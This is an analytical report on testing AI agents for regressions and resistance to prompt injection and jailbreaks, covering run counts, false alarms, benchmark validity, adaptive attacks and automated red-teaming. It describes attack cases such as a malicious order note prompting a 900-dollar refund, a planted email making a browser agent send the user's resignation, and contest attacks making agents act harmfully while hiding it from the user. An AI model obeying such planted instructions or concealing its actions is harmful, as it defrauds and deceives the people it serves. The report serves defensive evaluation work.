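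The payment log avoids the problem. Anthropic's guide includes an invented example of a refund agent, with checks that include a 100-dollar maximum on the refund tool and the final status of the refund and the support ticket. The final status matters because a tool call doesn't always lead to a payment. If the model calls the tool for a 900-dollar refund and the payment software blocks it, no money moves. The shop might still record the attempt as a less serious failure, since only one of its two defences worked.

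Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* shows why the script should check more than the expected action. Toloka, which sells AI data and evaluation, ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same 711 business workflows. Every matched configuration of GPT-5.6 scored lower, although two GPT-5.6 models had beaten GPT-5.5 on most public agent tests. Where a workflow went from reliably passing to reliably failing, two-thirds of the failures were extra actions or wrong written values, such as duplicate records. These are a vendor's figures on private data, but a shop's assistant could fail in the same way. An assistant that used to pay a valid refund once might start paying it twice, and a script that checks only whether the refund went through would miss the error.

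It is possible to be too strict about actions as well. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't think of. Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result. (An airline might see this differently, which is a reason to write down whose interests the test protects.)

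### How many runs a case needs

Because the assistant's behaviour varies, each case also needs a number of runs. Two of the studies show how badly a single run does.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of a small Llama model on 2,000 exam questions, running each question ten times per version. A single run per version missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. Of the 329 changes that the single runs showed, 83 (25%) were noise. The single runs used temperature zero and the repeated runs didn't, so that difference may explain some of the disagreement.

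Xu and Wu's data don't have this problem, because they drew their single runs from the same set of 50. Across their three comparisons of models, performance on a question became reliably worse in 202 cases. In single runs, the answer changed from right to wrong in only 87 of these. It also did so in 88 other cases that the full data didn't confirm as regressions, including 8 where performance had reliably improved. A team that ran each case once would have missed more than half of the real regressions, and about half of the regressions it flagged would have been unconfirmed.

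The number of runs depends on how rare a failure the shop wants to catch. Rearranging the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the number needed for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs with probability p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. A failure that occurs in 20% of runs needs 14 runs. One that occurs in 2% of runs needs 149.

Even after 50 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be close to 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. If customers wrote 100 malicious notes a year, a 6% rate would cost the shop about six payments of 900 dollars, or 5,400 dollars.

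This is a strong argument for fixing failures in ordinary software where possible. A limit in the payment software gives the same result every time, so a couple of direct requests are enough to test it. If the only defence is a sentence in the system prompt, the shop needs hundreds of runs and still won't be certain that the defence works.

### False alarms

More cases and more runs also produce more accidental failures. Suppose the suite has 300 cases, and each fails by chance 0.5% of the time even though nothing is wrong. The judge might misread a reply, or the test copy of the shop might time out. With one run per case, the chance of at least one false alarm is

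1 − 0.995^300 = 78%

If any failure blocks a release, the shop will block almost four in five releases for no reason. People will start ignoring the suite within a month or so, which will make it useless.

Rerunning a failed case and blocking the release only if it fails again prevents false alarms very well, but it misses most regressions that appear in only a small share of runs. The table compares several rules, using a case that has started to fail in 20% of runs as the real regression.

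| Rule for each case | Releases with a false alarm | Chance of catching a 20% failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run once, block on a failure | 78% | 20% |
| Run once, rerun a failure once, block if it fails again | 0.7% | 4% |
| Run 20 times, block on any failure | Practically 100% | 99% |
| Run 20 times, block on 2 or more failures | 74% | 93% |
| Run 20 times, block on 3 or more failures | 4% | 79% |
| Run 20 times, give any case that fails 100 more runs, block on 5 or more failures in those | 0.5% | 99% |

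The last rule does best because its extra runs go to cases that have already shown some sign of trouble. On average, about 29 of the 300 cases would need them, so a release would take roughly 8,900 runs instead of 6,000. However, the rule would catch a failure that occurs in 2% of runs less than 2% of the time. Any rule that allows failures in 0.5% of runs would need many more runs to easily catch those that occur in 2%. Even with 50 runs per model, Xu and Wu had to classify between 7.6% and 24.7% of questions as inconclusive, depending on the test and the update.

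The shop shouldn't apply this rule to the 900-dollar refund. Tolerating a few chance failures makes sense when the judge may be wrong, but here the payment log confirms that 900 dollars left the account. One payment in 200 runs is therefore a real failure, with a rate of about 0.5%. Because the correct rate is zero and the check is reliable, this case can have the strictest rule in the suite without raising many false alarms.

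A reasonable policy would depend on both severity and the type of check. A critical case with a reliable check blocks the release after one failure. A case that relies on a judge gets extra runs, and a person reads the failed replies before deciding whether to block the release. Low-severity cases are grouped into slices. The team should choose the thresholds before it sees the results, because a team that is late with a release can easily dismiss a failure as bad luck.

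Anthropic says regression tests should pass nearly 100% of the time. It separates them from "capability" tests, which start with a low pass rate and give developers something to improve. Once an agent passes a capability test consistently, the test can move into the regression suite. Mixing the two makes it almost impossible to write a rule that blocks a release when a test fails, because some of the tests are expected to fail.

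For products where customers expect consistency, Anthropic also recommends reporting the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. For an attack case, even this measure overstates the product's reliability, because the attacker chooses how many attempts to make.

### Organisations that describe the practice

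Several companies describe parts of this practice. A course from Anthropic teaches teams to write a test for each production incident they own and keep it in the suite as a regression test. The suite runs on a schedule and after any change to the agent's instructions, and a change that lowers the pass rate is reviewed before it goes in. One example test, from an insurer, seems from its name to check that personal data stays out of the logs.

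Anthropic's longer guide says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start with, and recommends looking for them in the bug tracker and support queue. It cites Descript, which makes video-editing software and regularly runs separate suites for measuring quality and testing for regressions.

Google says it catalogues new prompt injection attacks on its Workspace office software from internal and external programmes and uses them to improve its defences. AWS tells teams to send each confirmed finding to the developers responsible, track it until they fix it, and then retest automatically. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* reports 38 evaluation runs, each of which informed a decision to promote, hold or roll back a release.

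After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said that it needed to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, as it does for other safety risks (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apparently, it had not always blocked launches for such problems before.

These accounts show that serious developers consider the practice worthwhile, but they are much weaker evidence that it works. Anthropic, for example, doesn't say how many returning failures its regression tests have caught or missed. Companies that sell models, cloud services or testing tools also have an interest in customers running more tests. The better evidence is indirect. The update studies show that updates regularly break behavior that used to work, and a stored test is the easiest way to notice when a particular behavior breaks.

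### Keeping the suite useful

A regression suite tends to grow until nobody understands it. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it worked best for a dedicated team to own the testing infrastructure while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the cases. At the shop, one developer might maintain the scripts while the refunds desk writes down the correct answers.

The first problem is that duplicates can distort the pass rate. If testers find 30 wordings of the note attack and add each as a separate case to a suite that then totals 300, one weakness accounts for 10% of the cases, and a single change to the note filter could shift the overall pass rate. It's better to store the wordings as variants of one case and report the result once, while keeping the individual results for whoever fixes the failure. Testers should group cases by the underlying weakness, not by how similar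 they look. Two nearly identical notes may succeed for different reasons, one because the model obeyed it and the other because the filter didn't read that field.

Deciding when to retire a case is harder. Removing the feature it tests is a good reason. For example, if the shop deletes the note field, the case no longer tests anything a customer could do. A case that has passed for two years is still worth keeping, because a later change could bring the failure back. If the runs become too expensive, the shop can run old low-severity cases once a month instead of at every release. It should archive retired cases with an explanation, in case someone brings the note field back.

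Sometimes the case is still relevant but its correct answer has changed. If the shop raises the assistant's limit to 150 dollars, the old test for refunds above 100 dollars will start to fail for a legitimate reason. The owner should approve the new limit and record the date. Otherwise a developer in a hurry may edit a failing test instead of fixing the product.

A test case can also become less useful when the model changes, even if nobody edits it. In the Gemma study, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. If an old attack fails against a new model, the model may still be vulnerable to different wording. After a change of model, testers should keep the old variants and write new ones with the same aim.

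The suite needs some secrecy because it contains working attacks on the shop's product. If it leaks before a fix is complete, a customer could copy the note. Secrecy also keeps the score meaningful, which is partly why MLCommons keeps its benchmark prompts private. But developers need to see a failure to fix it, so the shop can show them the original attack and a few variants and keep the rest for the retest. If the fix stops only the wordings the developers saw, they have probably blocked phrases without removing the weakness.

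The judge can change as well. If the shop uses a vendor's language model to decide whether replies are acceptable, an update to that model can change the scores even when the assistant stays the same. A more lenient judge is dangerous because it would pass a failure that has returned. The shop can check for this by having the judge score a fixed set of, say, 200 replies that people have already labelled. If the judge disagrees with the labels on 4 replies in January and 14 in June, the judge has changed, and the shop should correct it before comparing results from those two dates.

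It should then rejudge the old replies with the corrected judge, which is possible only if it saved them. Xu and Wu published all 135,000 responses so that others could rescore them without querying models that might have changed or disappeared.

People also have to read some of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a marking script that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With those problems fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic treats a task that fails on all of many attempts as more likely to be broken than too hard. That rule works well for the legitimate refunds in the shop's suite, but it is dangerous for the attacks, because an attack case that fails every time may mean that anyone can collect 900 dollars.

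## Does a good score on a fixed suite predict resistance to a real attacker?

Standard suites and regression suites both consist of attacks that somebody chose in advance, while a real attacker can study the product and change tactics. Critics conclude that a good score is little evidence of how well a product will hold up. Defenders reply that the score can still be useful for comparing models, even if it understates the real risk. A company choosing between two models wants to know which is harder to attack, and a suite could rank them correctly even if both would do much worse against a determined person.

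Both sides could be right. The blind search in FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, underestimated how easily experts could jailbreak the weakest models, but still found roughly where those models were weak. CAISI accepts part of each argument. It thinks comparing models can help users choose between them, and that tests must keep changing because attackers do.

### From 11% to 81%

The critics' best-known evidence is a test that CAISI published in January 2025. The test attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo, a suite with four simulated environments (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking).

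The new version of Sonnet resisted the existing attacks much better than the previous version had, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the Workspace user tasks, and tested them on other Workspace tasks that they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

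Setting tasks aside was important because a criminal usually can't see what the victim will ask the agent to do. An attack that worked only on the tasks its makers had practised on would be much less of a threat. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had developed them in Workspace. Someone could therefore practise on a home-made imitation of a shop's assistant and have a fair chance against the real one. (CAISI's results on repeated attempts and separate malicious tasks came from the same project.)

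The test covered one model, so it shows how badly a score can understate the danger but not whether scores misrank models. If the new attacks had succeeded 95% of the time against the older Sonnet, the old benchmark would have correctly ranked the newer version as safer, while greatly understating the danger for both.

### Twelve defences with good scores

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt, and some train the model on example attacks. Others filter suspicious text or run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

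For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it and gave it plenty of computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Two defences that change the prompt had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The most resistant of the four filters failed 71% of the time.

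The study also included a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo tasks. The participants beat every challenge.

These rates are not the chance that any one attack will work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on the attacker's resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A shop also cares how long that takes. In the contest's scenario for a defence called MELON, 11.1% of submissions (about one in nine) succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, compared with 0.4% (one in 250) when MELON was protecting it. A customer might well give up before the 250th try. Another defence, the filter PromptGuard, seemed not to help at all. Submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.8% of the time with the filter and 9.3% without it. Each comparison used a single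 scenario, so neither is a reliable estimate of how well the defence works.

Researchers rarely publish a defence that fails its own test, so nearly all twelve defences in the study began with good scores. The study therefore can't show whether defences with good scores hold up better than those with bad ones. It does show that a score near zero doesn't guarantee that a defence will resist a real attacker.

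*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a much smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues did, probably in part because its attackers were weaker. On the small model Qwen3-4B, averaged across a range of defences, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On a small Llama model the gap was 11.5 points. Some of the defences with the best fixed scores, including MELON, still failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks. Running the adaptive attacks on 40 cases selected for being vulnerable may have widened even this gap, and the paper is promoting a defence of its own.

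A good result on an adaptive test also deserves some suspicion, because the attack may have been weak. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence against prompt injection, tried an automated adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the models and defences. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

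### A contest against 13 models

A suite can rank models usefully only if some models are consistently harder to attack than others. The best evidence that some are comes from the public contest that CAISI helped to analyse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) gives the full results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, operating a computer through its screen, and using tools such as email. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user.

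Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Luck is unlikely to explain a 17-fold difference over thousands of attempts. Participants saw the models under random aliases, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. The models' ranking also stayed largely the same as attempts accumulated.

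The percentages themselves are less useful. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. The organisers also made attacks easier by asking vendors to turn off their extra filters, but harder by limiting each attack to one turn. Participants also chose where to spend their time. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the contest and commented on its design, though Gray Swan, a security company, ran it, and government institutes and other AI companies also advised.

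The 0.5% average also obscures a lot of variation between scenarios. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final rates, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A shop choosing Opus 4.5 would want to know whether its own assistant resembled the 13 scenarios where attackers succeeded or the 24 where they failed.

### Why the source of the attacks matters

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others, and the results help explain why a good score can be misleading.

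| Where the attacks first succeeded | Success rate when tried on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model | 44–81% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a strong model tend to work on weaker ones, but the reverse is rare. If a suite contains only attacks collected from weak models, nearly all of them will fail against any strong model, so the suite can't show which of two strong models is more resistant or whether either would survive a better attack. Attacks collected from the strongest models make a much harder test. A good score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models the attacks originally beat.

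The rerun also worked as a fixed suite, and it ranked the models imperfectly. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the worst in the contest, but in the rerun attacks succeeded against it less often (45%) than against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). Noise may explain part of this, since each attack ran once per model and some failed even against the model they had originally worked on.

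A fixed suite can also put the models used to build it at a disadvantage. Only 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest. It may be a real improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also benefited because nobody wrote these attacks to target it.

### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan has run further competitions and built benchmarks from the attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results from one of these benchmarks in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model). Anthropic had stopped using an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The new benchmark had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked on many models.

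Anthropic also ran harder tests. For coding and computer use, it used an automated attacker that learns from its results. For web browsing, it used attacks by professional red teamers. The table shows results for four models with reasoning on and prompt injection safeguards off. The benchmark column gives the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, while the other columns give the share of attempts that succeeded, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

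| Model | Fixed benchmark | Automated attacker, coding | Automated attacker, computer use | Red teamers' attacks, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Benchmark scores were a poor predictor of how the models ranked in resistance to attack. Sonnet 5 had the worst benchmark score but was the most resistant in coding and browsing. Mythos 5 scored almost the same as Opus 5 on the benchmark but was about eight times as easy to attack through a browser.

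The benchmark might still distinguish well between models that are further apart. Attacks on other companies' models succeeded within 15 attempts between 16.5% and 43.9% of the time, well above the rates for all four Claude models. Anthropic didn't run its harder tests on those models, so we can't tell from the table whether they would also have done worse there.

The harder tests weren't fully adaptive either. Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. The browser attacks came from testing Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1, which may be one reason its successor, Opus 4.8, did so badly on them. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, the July browser attacks never succeeded against three of the four models and almost never against Opus 4.8. But given what happened to the twelve defences,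 it would be unwise to assume that attackers who had practised against the safeguards would do equally badly.

The benchmark seems to have been an even worse predictor in September, by which time it had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 had the best score Anthropic had seen on it, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5. But the automated coding attacker succeeded on 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5.

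When a safety filter stops certain requests to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened in roughly half of the benchmark's coding runs. Opus 4.8 had done badly against the coding attacker in July, so some of the 9.26% may be Opus 4.8's failures. Opus 5's rate was 0.56% in July, before Anthropic included these substitutions in the test. The ranking can therefore reverse because the system around the model changes.

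Results from different companies' tests can also conflict. On the July benchmark, which included three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content gave the opposite order, with attacks succeeding 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The small differences in OpenAI's test may be due to chance, but a company that saw only that test would think the choice of version mattered much less than a company that saw only the July benchmark.

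### Jailbreaks on newer models

Jailbreak tests give the defenders somewhat more support. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude models with 7,826 harmful goals and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play prompts, succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An automated attacker that adjusted to the model's replies achieved 8.5% of the goals against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

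Franco made six fixed attempts for each goal, so the percentages have different denominators. Even if every fixed success had been on a different goal, the fixed attacks would have achieved only about 1.0% and 0.2% of the goals. The fixed test greatly underestimated what an adaptive attacker could do, but did put the two models in the right order. (With two models, a coin would manage that half the time.)

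Franco also compared three models using persuasive rewrites of each request, written without seeing any of the target's replies. This attack achieved 0.4% of the goals against Fable 5, 3.0% against Opus 4.8 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. The adaptive attacker achieved 5.0%, 8.5% and 8.8%, which puts the models in the same order. The simpler test therefore ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. The gap between the most and least resistant models was 18-fold in that test and less than twofold under the adaptive attack. The comparison is imperfect because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1.

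Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and the easiest to jailbreak, although it had done best on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. A good score against one kind of attack doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

### Fifteen models, tested both ways

The broadest direct comparison is Cisco's May 2026 study of 15 closed models. Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts. Cisco also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks.

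The two methods ranked the models differently. For eight of the 15 models, the two success rates differed by more than 15 points, and neither method gave the higher rate every time.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

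Cisco concludes that single-prompt results are not a reliable guide to multi-turn resistance, though in its data the two partly track each other. Seven models, including all five from Anthropic, failed on fewer than 5% of the single prompts, and none had a multi-turn failure rate above 25%. Six other models failed on 18% or more of the single prompts, and five of those had multi-turn failure rates above 28%. The exception, Nova 2 Lite, had the best multi-turn result of all. A buyer who used the single prompts to draw up a shortlist would have avoided the worst models but missed the best one. The buyer would also have been badly wrong to treat GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 as equally resistant in conversation because their single-prompt scores differed by only half a point.

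Cisco's study has its own weaknesses. The company chose many of the prompts because they were known to work well. The multi-turn attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, about 97 per model, and attacks within one conversation aren't independent. The models also ran without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, so a single setting can change the results a lot.

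### How much a good score is worth

A bad score usually means that existing attacks work on the model, so an attacker may only have to copy a message from the internet. The score can still be misleading if the judge is wrong or if a limit elsewhere in the product would stop the harm. But a shop that finds its assistant obeys well-known malicious notes has found a definite weakness and should act on it.

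How well a good score predicts resistance depends mostly on how many vulnerable products also get one. Suppose 50 of 100 shopping assistants would withstand a week of skilled attack, and all 50 do well on a standard suite. If 40 of the 50 vulnerable assistants also do well, because their developers have defended against the well-known attacks, then 50 of the 90 assistants with good scores are resistant, or 56%. That is barely above the 50% one could have assumed without any test. If only 10 of the vulnerable assistants do well, the figure rises to 83%. In both cases, every assistant with a bad score is vulnerable.

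These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The twelve-defence study suggests that vulnerable systems often get good scores, at least when their makers choose the test.

Large differences that persist across several tests are better evidence than any single score. Claude models had the lowest rates in the 2026 contest, did much better than other companies' models on Gray Swan's later benchmarks, and were among the more resistant models in Cisco's conversations. This matters when choosing a model for an agent that reads messages from strangers. But a difference between 2.0% and 2.6% on one benchmark is no reason to choose Opus 5 over Mythos 5.

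### An experiment that would settle it

The direct way to settle the disagreement is to record suite scores before an adaptive exercise and compare them with its results. If the scores are recorded afterward, someone could add the new attacks to the suite and then claim it predicted them.

The exercise would need many systems, perhaps 30, from companies with good and bad records. Four aren't enough, because two unrelated rankings of four systems will match exactly by chance one time in 24. The systems should be complete products with their filters switched on. The attackers shouldn't know the suite scores, and they should have the same goals, time and money for each system. The organisers should record how much effort the first success took, because attackers might break all 30 systems, as they did all 13 models in the contest, and a yes-or-no result wouldn't show which systems were more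 resistant.

The analysis should look separately at the systems with the best scores. If the suite predicts attacker effort well across all 30 systems but not among the top ten, it can rule out weak products but can't help buyers choose among strong ones. The existing evidence suggests this is the case, but it comes from too few systems to be sure. If the scores also predicted effort among the top ten, much of the critics' argument would no longer hold.

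Much of this may take less work than it sounds. Dziemian and colleagues hope to hold new rounds of the competition every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. If Gray Swan ran its existing benchmark on those models just before each round and published the scores, each round would test how well the scores predict the competition's results.

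## Can automated attackers replace human testers?

A fixed list of attacks can't adjust to the product the way a determined person would. Since late 2025, AI companies have described automation that can, in which a model practises against one product and changes its attack based on the results. If it does this as well as a skilled tester, a company could run an adaptive attacker every night for the price of the computing.

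### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker built for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI trained the attacker, a language model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and so makes successful behaviour more likely.

The attacker drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if it had come across the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to improve the draft, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version. The record is more useful than a pass or fail because it can show that the agent nearly obeyed or that it never noticed the text. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage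 over a criminal.

OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. One new class of attacks led to an update for all Atlas users. In the published example, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

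OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. The post doesn't give success rates, the number of new strategies, how long the human testers worked, or what they found that the attacker missed. The claim is good evidence that an automated attacker can add to what human testers find, but it doesn't show that one can replace them.

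### People against programs in 2024

In 2024, human testers were clearly better than automated attackers. OpenAI wrote that year that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or invent new ones that didn't work.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked four defended versions of a small Llama model, using 240 requests from HarmBench. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and a second tester started afresh if the first only partly succeeded. The researchers also ran six automated methods against three of the defences and counted a request as a success if any of the six worked. The human testers still succeeded more often, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Against the fourth defence, a closed product, the testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, while its makers had reported a 0% success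 rate for every automated attack they tried.

The human testers could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the humans' successful attacks took more than one message, so Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the rates. Much of the gap may have come from this difference, and automated attackers can now hold conversations too.

Another of their results has held up better. Automated attacks had made the closed product look more resistant than one of the open defences, but people found the closed product easier to jailbreak. A program's failure to break a system was a poor guide to whether a person could. People still outperformed automated search in the October 2025 study of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues, succeeding in every tested scenario while automated search succeeded in 69%.

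### Scripts against typing by hand

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, with far more data. They work for Dreadnode, a security company that runs Crucible, a free website of hacking puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the player tries to extract a secret string from a model, and the site immediately confirms a correct answer. Over 400 days, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts on 30 puzzles involving language models. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

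These figures are shares of pairings of one person with one puzzle in which the person ever solved the puzzle. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. Mulla and colleagues called a pairing automated if the person used a script at any point, and in 187 of the 347 automated pairings (54%) the person also worked by hand. The study therefore compares people who wrote programs with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about how a program would do without a person.

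The players chose their own methods. People who can write a script are probably better at security in general, and someone who bothers to write one probably means to keep trying. A visitor who sent three messages out of curiosity and left counts as a manual failure. The researchers also used the number of messages to sort the sessions, starting from a rule that more than 1,000 requests meant automation and ten or fewer meant manual work. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, a difference that would usually give automated sessions more success even if their messages were no better.

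Mulla and colleagues also warn that players were more likely to automate the harder puzzles, but this seems to matter less. A rough correction using their results for each puzzle suggests that manual players would have solved about 48% if they had faced the same mix of puzzles as the automated players, almost exactly their actual rate. The gap must come from the players' skill, their persistence or the automation itself, and the data can't separate these.

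The puzzles also suit automation unusually well. A player knows that a secret exists and learns immediately when an attack has worked. One script got the secret out of a database on its 614th try. Trying that many times makes sense when there is certainly something to find. But a tester at the shop with the refund assistant first has to think of looking in the order notes, and doesn't know whether they offer a way in.

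When people succeeded, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. This comparison is unfair to automation, because few people will write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes.

### Models that work alone

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 70 Crucible puzzles without human help. Each model received the same starting material as a human player and could run code for up to 100 steps. Most models had ten runs at every puzzle. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 puzzles (61%) at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs. It succeeded in 62% of runs on ordinary prompt injection, but only 26% on puzzles that required breaking into the surrounding system and 14% on the hardest puzzles.

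No model solved the puzzles brig1 and brig2. Five of 90 people had solved brig1, and two of 39 had solved brig2. The models are long out of date, so these failures are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

Dawson and colleagues also report that models were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard puzzles. The human times seem to run from a player's first attempt to the solution, including nights, weekends and holidays. The average for brig1 is 2,440 hours, or more than three months, which is far longer than anyone would have actively worked on it. Models are certainly faster, but a company can't use this figure to estimate how many working hours it would save.

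A newer Dreadnode project, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, uses an agent to run a whole campaign. In its case study, the agent made 674 attacks on Llama 4 Scout in about three hours, covering 68 harmful goals, and the operator wrote no code. The headline success rate is 85%, although only 401 of the attacks (59.5%) produced a full jailbreak. The 85% may be the share of goals that the agent achieved at least once, since 58 of 68 is 85%.

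Attacks with no added disguise succeeded 80% of the time, so the model wasn't a difficult target. The agent also chose from a catalogue of known attacks, so it mainly automated setting them up and running them. That saves a lot of time, but the paper's claim to cut weeks to hours isn't based on a controlled comparison. The paper acknowledges that the agent's choices weren't tested against those of expert operators.

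Automated attackers have also been poor at explaining why their attacks work. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), earlier programs recorded which attacks succeeded but did not state why, so developers could do little beyond adding general filters. The paper's own agent stores claims about why an attack works that later tests can refute. A developer at the shop could do more with the claim "the assistant obeys notes when it opens an order" than with 200 notes that worked.

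### GPT-Red against the contestants

The best evidence that a program can outdo people came in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later OpenAI attacker, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained it against a group of models that were simultaneously learning to resist it, so it had to keep finding new attacks. The training used about as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks, the same weakness OpenAI had pointed out in 2024. Training against many different defenders made the attacks more varied.

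The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from Gray Swan's prompt injection contest. They removed the contestants' attacks, had models write new ones, and tried these on GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants when it wrote one attack without testing drafts on the target, and better than them when it could test drafts first. GPT-Red beat both GPT-5.5 setups by a wide margin.

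The contestants could practise too, and Dziemian and colleagues recorded about four trial conversations for every attack submitted for judging. But the contestants were members of the public with varying skill and time, while GPT-Red had trained on earlier OpenAI models. The organisers had also chosen the scenario, the harmful action and where the attack would be placed. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red isn't always better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The researchers also gave it less training on long conversations, images and requests for forbidden content.

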